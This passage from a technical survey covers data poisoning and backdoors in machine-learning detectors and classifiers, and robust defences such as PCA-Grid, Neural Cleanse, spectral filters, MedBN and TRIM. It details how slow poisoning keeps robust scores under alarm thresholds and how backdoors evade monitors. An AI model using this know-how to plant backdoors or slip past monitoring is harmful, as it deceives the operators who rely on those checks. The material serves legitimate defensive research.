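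Nelson used simulated traffic for these tests because the real Abilene data changed so much from week to week that PCA often performed badly even without poisoning. He modelled each flow as a fixed sum of regular cycles, with periods from 1.5 hours to a week, plus normally distributed noise and occasional harmless surges. He argues that if poisoning works on such well-behaved data, it should also work on more realistic traffic. This is a fair argument that PCA is weak, but it doesn't show that ANTIDOTE would hold up as well on real traffic, because slow poisoning is easier to spot when nothing else is drifting.

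Against PCA, growth of 5% a week raised the share of missed attacks to 50% in three weeks, and growth of 15% raised it above 70%. Even at 2% a week, PCA missed more than half of the attacks after ten weeks. In the single-week tests, the attacker needed an immediate increase of about 18% to reach 50%. If growth of 5% a week compounds, it reaches about 16% after three weeks, so the slow attacker needs nearly as much chaff in the end, but no single week looks very different from the one before.

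ANTIDOTE did much better. At growth rates of 1% and 2%, it still missed fewer than 20% of the attacks after ten weeks. At 5% and 15%, the share of missed attacks peaked within a few weeks and then fell, because ANTIDOTE flagged more and more of the chaff, which the operator discarded before retraining.

The rejection rates, the share of chaff each detector kept out of its next training set, help explain this. PCA rejected about 5% at the three slowest growth rates. At the 15% growth rate it rejected more at first, but after a month the poisoned model had dropped to the same level. ANTIDOTE rejected about 9% at the two slowest rates, and at the faster ones it was rejecting most of the chaff within a few weeks.

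With a rejection rate of 9%, 91% of the chaff got into the training data. ANTIDOTE therefore resists the slowest attacks mainly because the accepted chaff has a limited effect on the spatial median and the MAD, and filtering contributes little. Those attacks also slowly became more effective, though they seemed to level off towards the end of the 20 weeks.

### The attack that nobody optimised

The globally informed attack was the strongest of the three against PCA but the weakest against ANTIDOTE. Nelson explains that he had derived this attack to increase variance, which PCA maximises, and had not optimised any attack against the MAD. So PCA was tested against a nearly optimal attack, while ANTIDOTE was tested against attacks designed for another detector. Some of ANTIDOTE's advantage may come from this mismatch.

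A better attack might resemble the uninformed one, which remained as effective against ANTIDOTE as before, though its effect was still modest. Nelson attributes its continued effectiveness to the way it shifts roughly half of the windows by a constant amount, which leaves two equally plausible versions of normal traffic.

The two-pattern example shows how such an attack could work against the MAD. Suppose the attacker adds 5 units of chaff along the second pattern in half of the windows. The second pattern's variance rises to 1 + 0.25 × 5² = 7.25, which is still below the first pattern's 9, so PCA keeps the first pattern and detects the later surge. But the windows now form two groups, each about 2.5 units from the median. The scaled MAD is about 1.4826 × 2.5 = 3.7, which exceeds the first pattern's 3, so PCA-Grid switches to the second pattern. This attack needs two and a half times as much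 chaff as the earlier one, but the threat model allows an attacker to add chaff in half of the windows, since the attacker can send traffic along the chosen flow at any time.

Nelson thought it unlikely that any poisoning strategy could completely ruin ANTIDOTE, because it uses robust estimators, but he listed its worst-case attack as an open question. Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, worked out optimal attacks by an adversary who sees all the data and can then alter any of it within a fixed budget. They studied attacks on ordinary subspace learning, so they did not answer Nelson's question about the MAD-based version.

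### Slow poisoning of autoencoder detectors

Later detectors often replace PCA with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. As with PCA, a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether slow poisoning works on autoencoders that monitor industrial plants.

Kravchik and Shabtai used recordings from SWaT, a small-scale water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The attacker controls a sensor and moves its readings gradually towards a false water level, which could later make a tank overflow. The operator retrains only on readings that raised no alarm, so each step has to be small enough to avoid raising one. They assumed the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its internal weights. One of their two methods moves the readings towards the target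 in the largest steps that go undetected. The other works backwards through the training process to calculate which false readings would help the attacker most.

They could hide only four of the ten attacks, and only after shrinking those four to between a third and 70% of their original size. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of them. The fourth was small enough to pass without any poisoning, but lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped it. They concluded that these detectors resist poisoning well.

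*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020), a second paper from the same group, tested seven SWaT attacks and got very different results. When the autoencoder took two time steps as input, the method of largest steps hid all seven attacks, five of them with only one or two poisoned samples. When it took 30 time steps, the method hid six, with between 5 and 39 poisoned samples. The test data may explain part of the difference. The first paper used recorded attacks, in which the false readings often went far outside the normal range. The second applied the same manipulations to recordings of normal operation, because the true sensor values during the recorded attacks were unknown.

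In both papers, a tighter threshold helped the defender. Kravchik and colleagues found that lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 forced the attacker to use more poison and made many attacks fail, and that on the SWaT data it could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. Both papers tested slow poisoning, but with a fixed threshold and autoencoders trained to minimise squared error, so they don't show whether the median or the MAD would help an autoencoder.

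Tests of this kind remain rare for some types of detector. *METANOIA* (2025) presents a detector that analyses records of activity on a computer. The paper names only one earlier system of that type that was tested in depth against poisoning, and that test covered only software installation. METANOIA replays old data during retraining to avoid forgetting it, which makes it more sensitive to poisoning. In Nelson's tests, the operator trained only on the latest week of data, so the attacker had to keep sending chaff. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that when a detector keeps old samples, a single corruption can affect every later update.

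Other attacks on network detectors need far less poison. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted working backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, with almost no loss of performance on clean traffic. One sample in 100,000 has almost no effect on a median or a MAD, so an estimator can be highly robust statistically and still give no protection against such a backdoor.

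## Monitoring labels, batches, clients and retraining runs

A backdoor that barely moves the median and MAD of the training data still changes the trained model, and a defender can use the same two statistics to look for it in the model. The defender picks the units to monitor, such as the labels a classifier can output, reduces each unit to a single number, and computes each number's robust score against all the others. The defender then investigates the units with high scores.

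This only works if poisoning a unit changes its number noticeably, and if most of the units are clean.

### Output labels

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) applies the recipe to image classifiers. With a backdoor, one small patch makes the classifier assign the attacker's label to any image. Making it assign some other label to every image usually takes a much larger alteration. Neural Cleanse therefore searches for the smallest patch that works for each label and compares the sizes.

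A candidate trigger consists of a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel and sets how far the pattern replaces the image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label y, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · Σ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f is the model, ℓ is the classification loss, and Σ|m| is roughly the number of pixels replaced. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up with label y. The final Σ|m| is the label's number. They flag a label if its robust score exceeds 2, but only if its trigger is unusually small.

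The published code for *Neural Cleanse* includes an example infected model that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign. The median trigger size is 64.47, the MAD is 13.24, and label 33 has a trigger of size 16.12, so its score is (64.47 − 16.12)/13.24 = 3.65. It is unclear from the documentation whether that MAD already includes the factor 1.4826. If it doesn't, the robust score is 2.46, still above the threshold.

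Wang and colleagues tested six infected models, four in which they had poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data and two supplied by other researchers. All six scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. The method also flagged clean labels in two of the infected models, 23 of 1,283 in one face-recognition model and one of 2,622 in another. Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because they could patch those labels and lose less than 1% in accuracy. Their most effective patch, which briefly trains the model on images with the reconstructed trigger and the correct labels, reduced the success rate of the real triggers to below 7%.

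The search is slow when there are many labels. For the 1,283 faces it took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours if the defender stopped most of the searches early. For the largest models a full search could take 17 days.

Wang and colleagues also looked for attacks that would defeat the method, and found that large triggers did. In the traffic-sign model, the infected label no longer stood out from the clean ones once the trigger was bigger than 14 by 14 pixels (about a fifth of the image). A backdoor that works only on images of certain classes is also hard to find, because no small patch changes every image to the target label. The remedy is to search every pair of source and target labels, which takes 1,806 searches for 43 labels. They detected one such backdoor this way in a model that reads handwritten digits.

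The method also failed when too many labels were infected at once. It could handle at most 8 infected traffic signs out of 43 (19%), 3 digits out of 10, 375 faces out of 1,283 (29%), and 24 faces out of 65 in a smaller face recogniser (37%). These limits are well below the 50% breakdown point, probably because the infected labels shift the median and inflate the MAD. If the trigger sizes of clean labels are normally distributed and 19% of labels have far smaller triggers, a label must be 3.0 standard deviations below the clean mean to score 2. If 37% do, it must be 5.7 below. But a trigger can't be smaller than zero, and in the traffic-sign example zero is at most 4.9 scaled MADs below the median.

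Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences in *SoK* and independently tested Neural Cleanse and two later detectors on poisoned models. The detectors caught the BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack, whenever the attack itself worked.

### How often clean models raise an alarm

Wang and colleagues write that a label with a score above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This misreads the normal distribution. About 95% of clean labels score below 2, but that figure does not determine how many of the labels above 2 are infected.

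If a clean label exceeds the threshold with probability p, then n independent clean labels produce at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For normal data and a threshold of 2, p is 4.55% if the defender flags both unusually small and unusually large values, and 2.28% if the defender flags only unusually small ones.

| Clean labels | False alarm, two-sided | False alarm, one-sided | One-sided threshold for a 5% rate |
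|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 86% | 63% | 3.04 |
| 1,283 | almost certain | almost certain | 3.94 |

Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor, each model has 43 labels, and the one-sided test always catches the backdoored model. The test will also flag about 62 of the 99 clean models.

These figures also assume that the defender knows the true median and MAD. With ten labels, the estimates are poor, so the real rates are higher. Iglewicz and Hoaglin got a 10% rate at a threshold of 3.41, where the formula gives only 0.6%.

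The clean models that Wang and colleagues tested did much better than this. Even the model with 1,283 labels had no label scoring above 2, whereas normally distributed data would have produced about 29. Trigger sizes evidently don't follow a normal distribution, and probably have a short lower tail because they can't go below zero. But the two largest infected models were identical before infection, so there were only five distinct clean models. Five models without an alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 45%. A defender would do better to set the threshold by running the method on several clean models of the same kind. Abad and colleagues found that most papers on backdoor defences don't discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

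### Samples and clients in distributed training

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, used the MAD to look for poisoned radio signals. The attacker slightly rotates the phase of signals with one type of modulation and relabels them as another type. Poisoning 10% of the samples was enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time.

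Wang and colleagues had applied the MAD to trigger sizes. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu applied it to the activity of the network's last hidden layer and compared the results for clean and poisoned samples. The MAD rose as they added more poison. But with only 48 poisoned training samples per label, about 6% of a label's training data, the difference between clean and poisoned samples was not statistically significant. The other case they show has 480 poisoned samples, or 60%, which is past the breakdown point.

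A likely reason is that they used the MAD to summarise a group of samples. If 6% of a normally distributed group is poisoned, its scaled MAD rises by about 8% at most, however extreme the poison. That stability is useful in a baseline but makes the MAD poor at detecting a small minority of poisoned samples. To summarise a single unit, the defender needs a statistic that a few bad samples can change sharply, such as the mean or the maximum. The median and the MAD are then the right tools for comparing units.

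Davaslioglu and Sagduyu had more success with a method that maps the layer's activity into two or three dimensions and trains a classifier to separate clean from poisoned samples. It was over 98% accurate with 80 poisoned samples. However, training the classifier requires examples already marked as clean or poisoned, which a defender facing an unknown attack won't have.

*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) adapts this MAD method to a simulated network of 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data. Each vehicle trains a model to recognise malicious messages, then averages the model's parameters with those of neighbouring vehicles, which is called distributed federated learning. The attacker changes the position in some malicious messages to (0, 0) and relabels the messages as benign. The defence computes robust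 scores for the positions and removes every training sample that scores above 2.

The defence improved the detection of malicious messages by 38.8% over no defence, averaged across all the attack strengths tested. Demir and colleagues don't say whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points, or how many clean samples the rule removed. The result probably also depends on where the vehicles were. If positions are spread evenly along an axis, the MAD is a quarter of the range, so even a vehicle at the end scores only 0.5/(1.4826 × 0.25) = 1.35. The rule would then remove nothing, wherever in the area the attacker put the trigger.

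Both studies used the MAD to judge samples. A defender could also use it to compare clients, by measuring the loss of each client's model on trusted data or its distance from the coordinate-wise median of all the models. In the vehicle study, the backdoor fooled the network barely 20% of the time when the attacker poisoned ten vehicles, and it took 70 vehicles to reach 90%. Comparing clients might work against ten poisoned vehicles, because the honest majority would determine the median and the MAD. If 70 of the 94 vehicles were poisoned, they would determine both, and the honest vehicles would look like outliers.

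False alarms also add up over the rounds. With 94 honest vehicles and a one-sided threshold of 2, about two vehicles would exceed it in each round, producing some 430 flags over the 201 rounds that Demir and colleagues ran. Many of these flags would probably fall on the same few vehicles, those whose roads differ most from the others'.

### Batch statistics inside a network

Many neural networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature z:

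z′ = γ · (z − μ)/√(σ² + δ) + β

Here γ and β are learned, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean μ and variance σ² normally stay fixed after training. Under test-time adaptation, the model recomputes them from each batch of inputs to adjust to changes such as different weather. Each batch then acts as training data, so an attacker who supplies some of its images can change the predictions for other people's images.

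In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replaced μ with the batch median and σ² with the average squared distance from that median. This limits the effect of malicious images but doesn't flag any. They also tried the more thorough version, which uses the MAD for the spread. The table gives their results, in per cent, for two sets of deliberately degraded photographs. The attacker controlled 20% of each batch in CIFAR10-C and 10% in ImageNet-C.

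| Test set | Centre and spread | Error without attack | Success of targeted attack | Error under general attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | Mean, variance | 14.9 | 83.9 | 31.0 |
| CIFAR10-C | MedBN | 15.2 | 19.2 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR10-C | Median, MAD | 18.4 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| ImageNet-C | Mean, variance | 66.6 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-C | MedBN | 69.6 | 0.4 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet-C | Median, MAD | 85.1 | 0.3 | 85.0 |

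The MAD gave the best protection against targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular image misclassified. But on ImageNet-C, the MAD version made more errors with no attack than the ordinary version made under a general attack. Park and colleagues therefore kept the average squared distance.

The paper doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, but its formula suggests a cause. The formula uses the plain MAD without the factor 1.4826. For normal data, it therefore divides by a number about a third too small, and the layer's output is 1.48 times as widely spread as the output the network was trained on. Restoring the factor might recover some of the accuracy, but it would not recover all of it if the features are skewed or long-tailed, because the ratio between the MAD and the standard deviation then differs from feature to feature.

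MedBN's compromise leaves it vulnerable in theory, because the average squared distance, unlike the median, has no protection against a single extreme value. In practice, the attacker can only submit valid images, which limits how extreme the values get. MedBN still weakens as the malicious share grows. On CIFAR10-C, when 40% of the batch was malicious, targeted attacks succeeded 38% of the time against MedBN and 99% of the time against ordinary batch normalisation.

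### Successive retraining runs

An operator who retrains a model regularly can monitor each run by comparing it with earlier ones. At least three numbers are worth recording for each run.

Validation loss is the model's loss on trusted data that the poisoner can't reach. Like accuracy, it can miss a backdoor.

Parameter change is the distance ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖ between the new model's parameters and the previous model's. A jump suggests that the latest data had an unusual effect on the model. The measure is only useful if each run starts from the previous model, because two runs from different random starting points can end with very different parameters even on identical data.

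A rise in the share of data that the filter rejects may mean that someone is sending poisoned data, and a fall may mean that the filter has begun to accept it, as happened with the PCA detector in Nelson's boiling-frog tests.

Checking three numbers a week makes 156 checks a year. If the numbers are normally distributed, a two-sided threshold of 2 would produce about seven false alarms a year, while a threshold of 3.5 would produce about one every 14 years.

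Unpoisoned data also drifts, so an operator may prefer to compare each run only with recent ones. That makes slow poisoning very hard to notice. Suppose the validation loss rises by d with every run, without noise, and the operator compares each run with the previous 11. Measured from the loss of the run just before this window, the losses in the window are d, 2d, ..., 11d.

1. The median is 6d.
2. The distances from the median are 0, then d, 2d, 3d, 4d and 5d twice each. Their median, the MAD, is 3d.
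3. The next run has a loss of 12d, which is 6d from the median.
4. Its robust score is 6d/(1.4826 × 3d) = 1.35.

The d cancels, so the score is 1.35 whatever the slope. A loss that starts at 0.200 and rises by 0.002 per run will reach 0.300 after 50 runs, while its score stays well below a threshold of 2. A longer window doesn't help, because the values in it are evenly spread and the score tends to 1.35 as the window grows. If the loss grows by a fixed percentage instead, the score is higher, at 1.7 for growth of 5% per run and 2.6 for 15%.

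### Fixed references and cumulative sums

The simplest remedy is to compute the median and the MAD once, from runs whose data the operator has checked, and to keep them fixed. Suppose the trusted runs have a median loss of 0.200 and a scaled MAD of 0.004. If the loss then rises from the median by 0.002 per run, it exceeds a threshold of 3.5 scaled MADs on the eighth run.

But drift in clean data will also eventually trigger the alarm. The operator then has to check recent data and set a new reference, and any poison that the check misses becomes part of what counts as normal. Because this checking takes work, operators tend to have few trusted runs. A MAD computed from so few runs is imprecise, and with a fixed reference, that error affects every later comparison.

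Park and colleagues tested a moving average of batch statistics that starts from trusted values and gives 80% of the weight to the previous average and 20% to the new batch. With ordinary means and variances, this reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR10-C from 84% to 18%. The trusted starting values have only 11% of the weight after ten batches, so most of the benefit probably came from limiting the weight of each new batch. An attacker could still shift the average gradually over many batches. Park and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to old statistics can make the model less accurate on new data.

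Cumulative-sum tests look for small deviations that persist. Let zₜ be the score of run t against a trusted reference, this time keeping its sign. The test keeps a running total,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k absorbs ordinary fluctuations. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

If the loss rises by 0.0004 per run, a tenth of the scaled MAD, the fixed threshold of 3.5 catches it on the 36th run. Without noise, the cumulative sum would catch it on the 15th. The cumulative sum takes about 10 runs on average to detect a sudden, lasting rise of one standard deviation. A single-run test with the same false-alarm rate, about one in 940 runs, would take about 52.

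The cumulative sum also adds up errors in the reference. The median of 11 trusted runs is typically off by 0.38 standard deviations. If it is too low by that much, honest runs score 0.38 too high on average. This uses up most of the allowance, and false alarms come about every 70 runs instead of every 940. A larger k prevents this but lets slower poisoning through. An alarm also comes only after several poisoned models have gone into use. The last run at which S was zero gives a rough estimate of when the change began, so the operator can undo it only if they have kept the models and data from that far back.

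## Why checking one feature at a time is not enough

A poisoner can shift each feature of a sample so slightly that no feature's robust score looks unusual, but the small shifts can add up to a large one.

### Ten thousand small shifts

Suppose each clean sample has 10,000 independent, normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1. The poisoner adds samples that have the value 0.5 in every feature and make up 10% of the data.

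In any single feature, the poison lies half a standard deviation from the true centre, and 62% of clean values lie further out. The poison's robust score, computed from the poisoned data, is about 0.4, so no sensible threshold would flag it.

Combining the features into one distance makes the poison look even more ordinary. The poison lies √(10,000 × 0.5²) = 50 from the true centre, while clean samples typically lie √10,000 = 100 away, nearly all of them between 97 and 103. A filter that removes distant samples would remove clean samples before poisoned ones. The poisoner can also hide the suspiciously small distance of 50 by adding random noise with variance 0.75 to each feature, which raises the typical distance to 100.

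The *coordinate-wise median*, which takes the median of each feature separately, moves by 0.14 in each feature, the usual one-dimensional shift for 10% contamination. Over all 10,000 features, the total shift is 0.14 × √10,000 = 14. The ordinary mean moves by only 0.05 in each feature, or 5 in total. The median moves further because poison at 0.5 shifts it as much as poison at 500. With the added noise, some of the poison falls on the other side of the median, which then moves by about 5.5. The spatial median, which ANTIDOTE used as its centre, moves by about 11.

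### Following the excess variance

The poison does stand out in one direction. Give every feature the same weight, scaled so that the direction has length 1, and each sample's position along it is the sum of its features divided by 100. Clean samples then have mean 0 and variance 1, as they do in any direction, but the poison sits at 5,000/100 = 50. The variance of the mixture is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 50² ≈ 226

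Diakonikolas and Kane explain why poison that moves the mean far always leaves such a trace. If a share ε of the samples moves the mean by δ in some direction, those samples must lie on average δ/ε from the true centre in that direction. They therefore add at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance around the true centre, which is 250 in the example, or 225 when measured around the shifted mean. Poison scattered in random directions avoids leaving this trace, but its effects on the mean largely cancel. So the defender only has to find the poisoned samples that shift the mean in the same direction.

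A spectral filter uses this fact as follows.

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the samples.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If that variance is about what clean data would show, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each sample lies from the centre along that direction, and remove the most extreme samples or reduce their weight.
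5. Go back to step 1 with the new samples or weights.

In the example, the first round finds the common direction. The poison has a robust score of about 44 along it, so the median and the MAD work well once the defender knows which direction to check. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, got smaller errors by measuring distances in step 4 from the median instead of the mean. The filter has to repeat the steps because a poisoner can split the poison among several directions.

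The choice of cut-off in step 4 depends on what the defender knows about the clean data. If its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the defender can cut at a distance beyond which far more samples lie than such tails allow. If the defender knows only a limit on the variance, a random cut-off works. *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) describes a version that gives each sample a score, here its squared distance from the mean along the chosen direction. The filter draws a threshold uniformly between zero and the highest score and removes every sample above it, so a sample's chance of removal is proportional to its score. In the example, the poison scores 45² = 2,025 and clean samples score 26 on average, so one round removes all of the poison and, on average, 1.3% of the clean samples.

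Random variation limits what the filter can detect. With d features and n clean samples, the largest variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/n))² by chance. For 10,000 features, that is 4 with 10,000 samples and 17 with 1,000. Both are far below 226, but the filter could miss weaker poison whose variance falls below these values.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on normally distributed data with 100 to 400 features and 10% contamination. The errors of the plain mean, the spatial median and a rule that discards distant samples all grew with the number of features. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the clean samples alone. However, they found that a straightforward implementation of the theory removed no outliers in many realistic cases. They had to tune the cut-off until the filter removed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the assumed share of poison,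 ε, so the defender needs a rough idea of that share.

Another test used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, which form a rough map of Europe when plotted along their two main directions of variation. Added noise destroyed the map and the filter mostly restored it, but the filter also removed some genuine records of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey, so the filter treated a small group of genuine records as outliers, as the one-dimensional rule does.

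A spectral filter is safe only if the defender knows how much variance clean data should have. The network detectors in Nelson's study treated the directions of largest variation as normal traffic, which was correct on clean data. A filter that expected equal variance in all directions would have deleted some of that normal traffic.

### The Tukey median and the error bounds

The *Tukey median* extends the ordinary median to many dimensions and avoids the coordinate-wise median's problem. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that a flat surface through the point can leave on one side. The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth.

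In the example, the coordinate-wise median has a depth of about 10%, because a cut through it at right angles to the common direction has almost nothing but poison on one side. The true centre has a depth of 45%, because every cut through it has half of the clean data on each side. Every point of greatest depth lies within 0.28 of the true centre, however many features there are. Vepakomma's *Robustness in train and test time* gives a short proof that for normal data the error is of order ε.

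The Tukey median is hard to compute because the depth of a point depends on every direction, and the share of data beyond a cut in one direction reveals little about the share in another. With 10,000 features, even testing only the directions that weight each feature by +1 or −1 would require 2^10,000 tests, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Finding the exact Tukey median is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Variance is much easier to work with, because a single covariance matrix Σ gives the variance in every direction v as vᵀΣv, and standard methods quickly find the largest variance.

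The table gives each method's worst-case error, leaving out constant factors. "Sub-Gaussian" means the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and "variance at most σ²" applies in every direction.

| Method | Clean data | Error | At ε = 10%, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | Normal, unit variance, independent features | ε√d | 10 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Variance at most σ² | σ√(εd) | 32σ |
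| Spectral filter | Sub-Gaussian, unit variance in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.15 |
| Spectral filter | Variance at most σ² | σ√ε | 0.32σ |
| Tukey median | Normal, unit variance, independent features | ε | 0.1 |

These bounds hold even if the adversary inspects the clean samples before deciding which to replace. But the filter needs d/ε² samples under the first assumption and (d/ε) log d under the second, up to constants and logarithmic factors. In the example, both are about a million.

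### Gradients and hidden layers

A defender usually wants the mean of the features only in order to train a good model, so *Sever* (2018) applies the filter to gradients instead. The gradient of a sample's loss shows how strongly and in which direction that sample pulls on the model's parameters. Sever trains a model, computes every sample's gradient at the trained parameters, and looks for a direction in which the gradients vary too much. It removes the samples that are extreme in that direction and trains again. Each round either ends the process or removes at least one sample, so there can't be more rounds than samples.

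If the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, Sever ends at a point where the average clean gradient has size of order σ√ε, plus any error the training method leaves. A convex loss is flat only at its minimum, so a small gradient usually means the model is nearly optimal. A neural network's loss can also have small gradients at poor solutions, so the guarantee is less useful for neural networks.

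Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied a similar filter to a network's hidden layers. They trained the network on all the data, including the poison, and recorded the last layers' activity for each sample. For each label, they subtracted the mean activity, found the direction of largest variance, removed the samples furthest out along it, and retrained the network. In their explanation, the network learns to amplify the trigger because it predicts the label well. A patch that barely alters an image can therefore cause a large shift in the hidden layers. The method often removed all the poisoned samples, and the retrained network misclassified images with the trigger at a rate within 1% of a clean network's.

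Looking for high variance works less well if the poison is rare or subtle. If the clean samples have a variance of 1, poison that makes up a share ε of a label's samples and lies D standard deviations from the mean adds about εD². To double the variance, the poison must lie 10 standard deviations from the mean when ε is 1%, and 100 when ε is 0.01%. Backdoors can work at such low rates. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that in tests on models of program code, every attack configuration could succeed 100% of the time, even with 1% poison.

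*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against poisoned images that have correct labels and no visible trigger. The defence flagged 135 images in a class that contained 100 poisoned ones. Although the tests assumed that the defender knew which class to check, the defence found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them for one pair. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 15 of the 100, so in most pairs the poisoned images must have been less extreme than many of the clean ones.

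### Medians in federated learning

In federated learning, a central server often combines the clients' updates. Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two ways to combine gradients when some clients are "Byzantine", meaning that they may send anything at all. One is the coordinate-wise median, and the other is the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each coordinate before averaging.

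With m clients, n samples per client and a share α of malicious clients, the error of the trimmed mean is of order

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is ordinary sampling error. The first is small because each honest client averages over n samples, so honest gradients differ from one another by only about 1/√n, and malicious clients can't pull the result far outside that range. The median needs weaker assumptions about the data but has an additional error of order 1/n, because the median and the mean differ when the gradients are skewed. With 1,000 clients, 100 samples each and 10% malicious clients, the three terms are 0.010, 0.003 and 0.010.

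Those formulas don't show how the error depends on the number of parameters, d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that it can be √d times larger than necessary, for the same reason as in the 10,000-feature example. In a network with a million parameters, √d is 1,000. If 10% of the clients send updates that are slightly too high in every parameter, each parameter looks normal, but the combined model can still move a long way. The analysis by Yin and colleagues also assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. If they don't, their gradients differ even when n is large, so malicious clients can deviate further without standing out.

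### Poisoned points with small residuals

In regression, where the model predicts a number, poisoned points can escape the obvious check, which is to look for large residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted values). A point with unusual features can pull the fitted line towards itself, an effect statisticians call leverage, and this makes its own residual small.

Take five honest points on the line y = x, from (1, 1) to (5, 5), and one poisoned point at (20, 0). The least-squares line through the origin has slope

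Σxy/Σx² = 55/455 = 0.12

instead of 1. The poisoned point has a residual of 2.4 in size, while the honest points at 3, 4 and 5 have residuals of 2.6, 3.5 and 4.4. A filter that removes the point with the largest residual discards (5, 5), and the slope falls further, to 0.07.

Gradients are more informative than residuals here, because for squared error a point's gradient is its residual multiplied by its features. The poisoned point's gradient has magnitude 48, while the largest honest one has magnitude 22, so *Sever*'s approach would single out the poisoned point.

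*Huber loss* limits the effect of large residuals without removing any points. For a residual r and a chosen limit k, the loss is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 otherwise

A point's pull on the slope is then at most k times its x value. This limits the effect of wrong y values but not of extreme x values. In the example, the poisoned point can pull with up to 20k, while the five clean points together can pull with at most 15k. With k = 1, the fitted slope is 0.04, which is worse than the slope from ordinary least squares.

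*RANSAC* (random sample consensus) fits a model to a small random subset, counts how many of the other points fit it, and repeats this with new subsets until it finds a model that enough points fit. It does well in the example because a line through any one clean point passes through all the others. But larger models need larger subsets, which are rarely free of poison. If 20% of the data are poisoned, a random pair of points is clean 64% of the time, but a random subset of 25 is clean only about once in 265 tries.

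*TRIM* was designed for poisoning. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, its designers set out to fit a model and choose the clean points at the same time:

minimise over θ and I the loss of model θ on the points in I, where I contains n points

TRIM requires the defender to know or guess n, the number of clean points. It starts by fitting a model to a random set of n points. It then selects the n points with the smallest residuals under that model, refits the model to them, and repeats until the loss stops changing.

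TRIM's result can depend on its starting set. In the six-point example, where TRIM keeps five points, it finds the correct line immediately if the starting set leaves out the poisoned point. With any of the other five starting sets, it discards (5, 5) and stays at a slope of 0.07. A defender could run TRIM from several starting sets and keep the result with the lowest loss, which in this example would be the correct line, with a loss of zero.

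### How the regression defences compare

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (*Manipulating Machine Learning*, 2018) compared these defences on three prediction tasks: doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They used 1,400 records from each dataset and trained on a third of them. They scaled every value to between 0 and 1 and required the poison to stay within that range, so it could not have leverage as extreme as in the six-point example.

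Their strongest attack adjusts both the features and the target value of each poisoned point to maximise the model's error. On house prices, it raised the mean squared error of LASSO, a type of linear regression that favours models with few features, to 0.369. This corresponds to a typical error of about 61% of the price range. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half of the patients.

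They report these results for ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients:

| Defence | Reported effect on mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 60 times that of the unpoisoned model |
| Huber loss | 3.3 times that of the undefended model |
| RONI | 18% above that of the undefended model |
| RANSAC | 4.7 times that of the unpoisoned model |
| TRIM | Within 1% of that of the unpoisoned model |

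Nelson and colleagues built RONI (reject on negative impact) for spam, to filter out samples that noticeably harm performance. Jagielski and colleagues think it failed because each poisoned point did too little harm to notice. They think Huber loss and RANSAC failed because the poison closely resembled clean data. TRIM was the fastest defence, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data.

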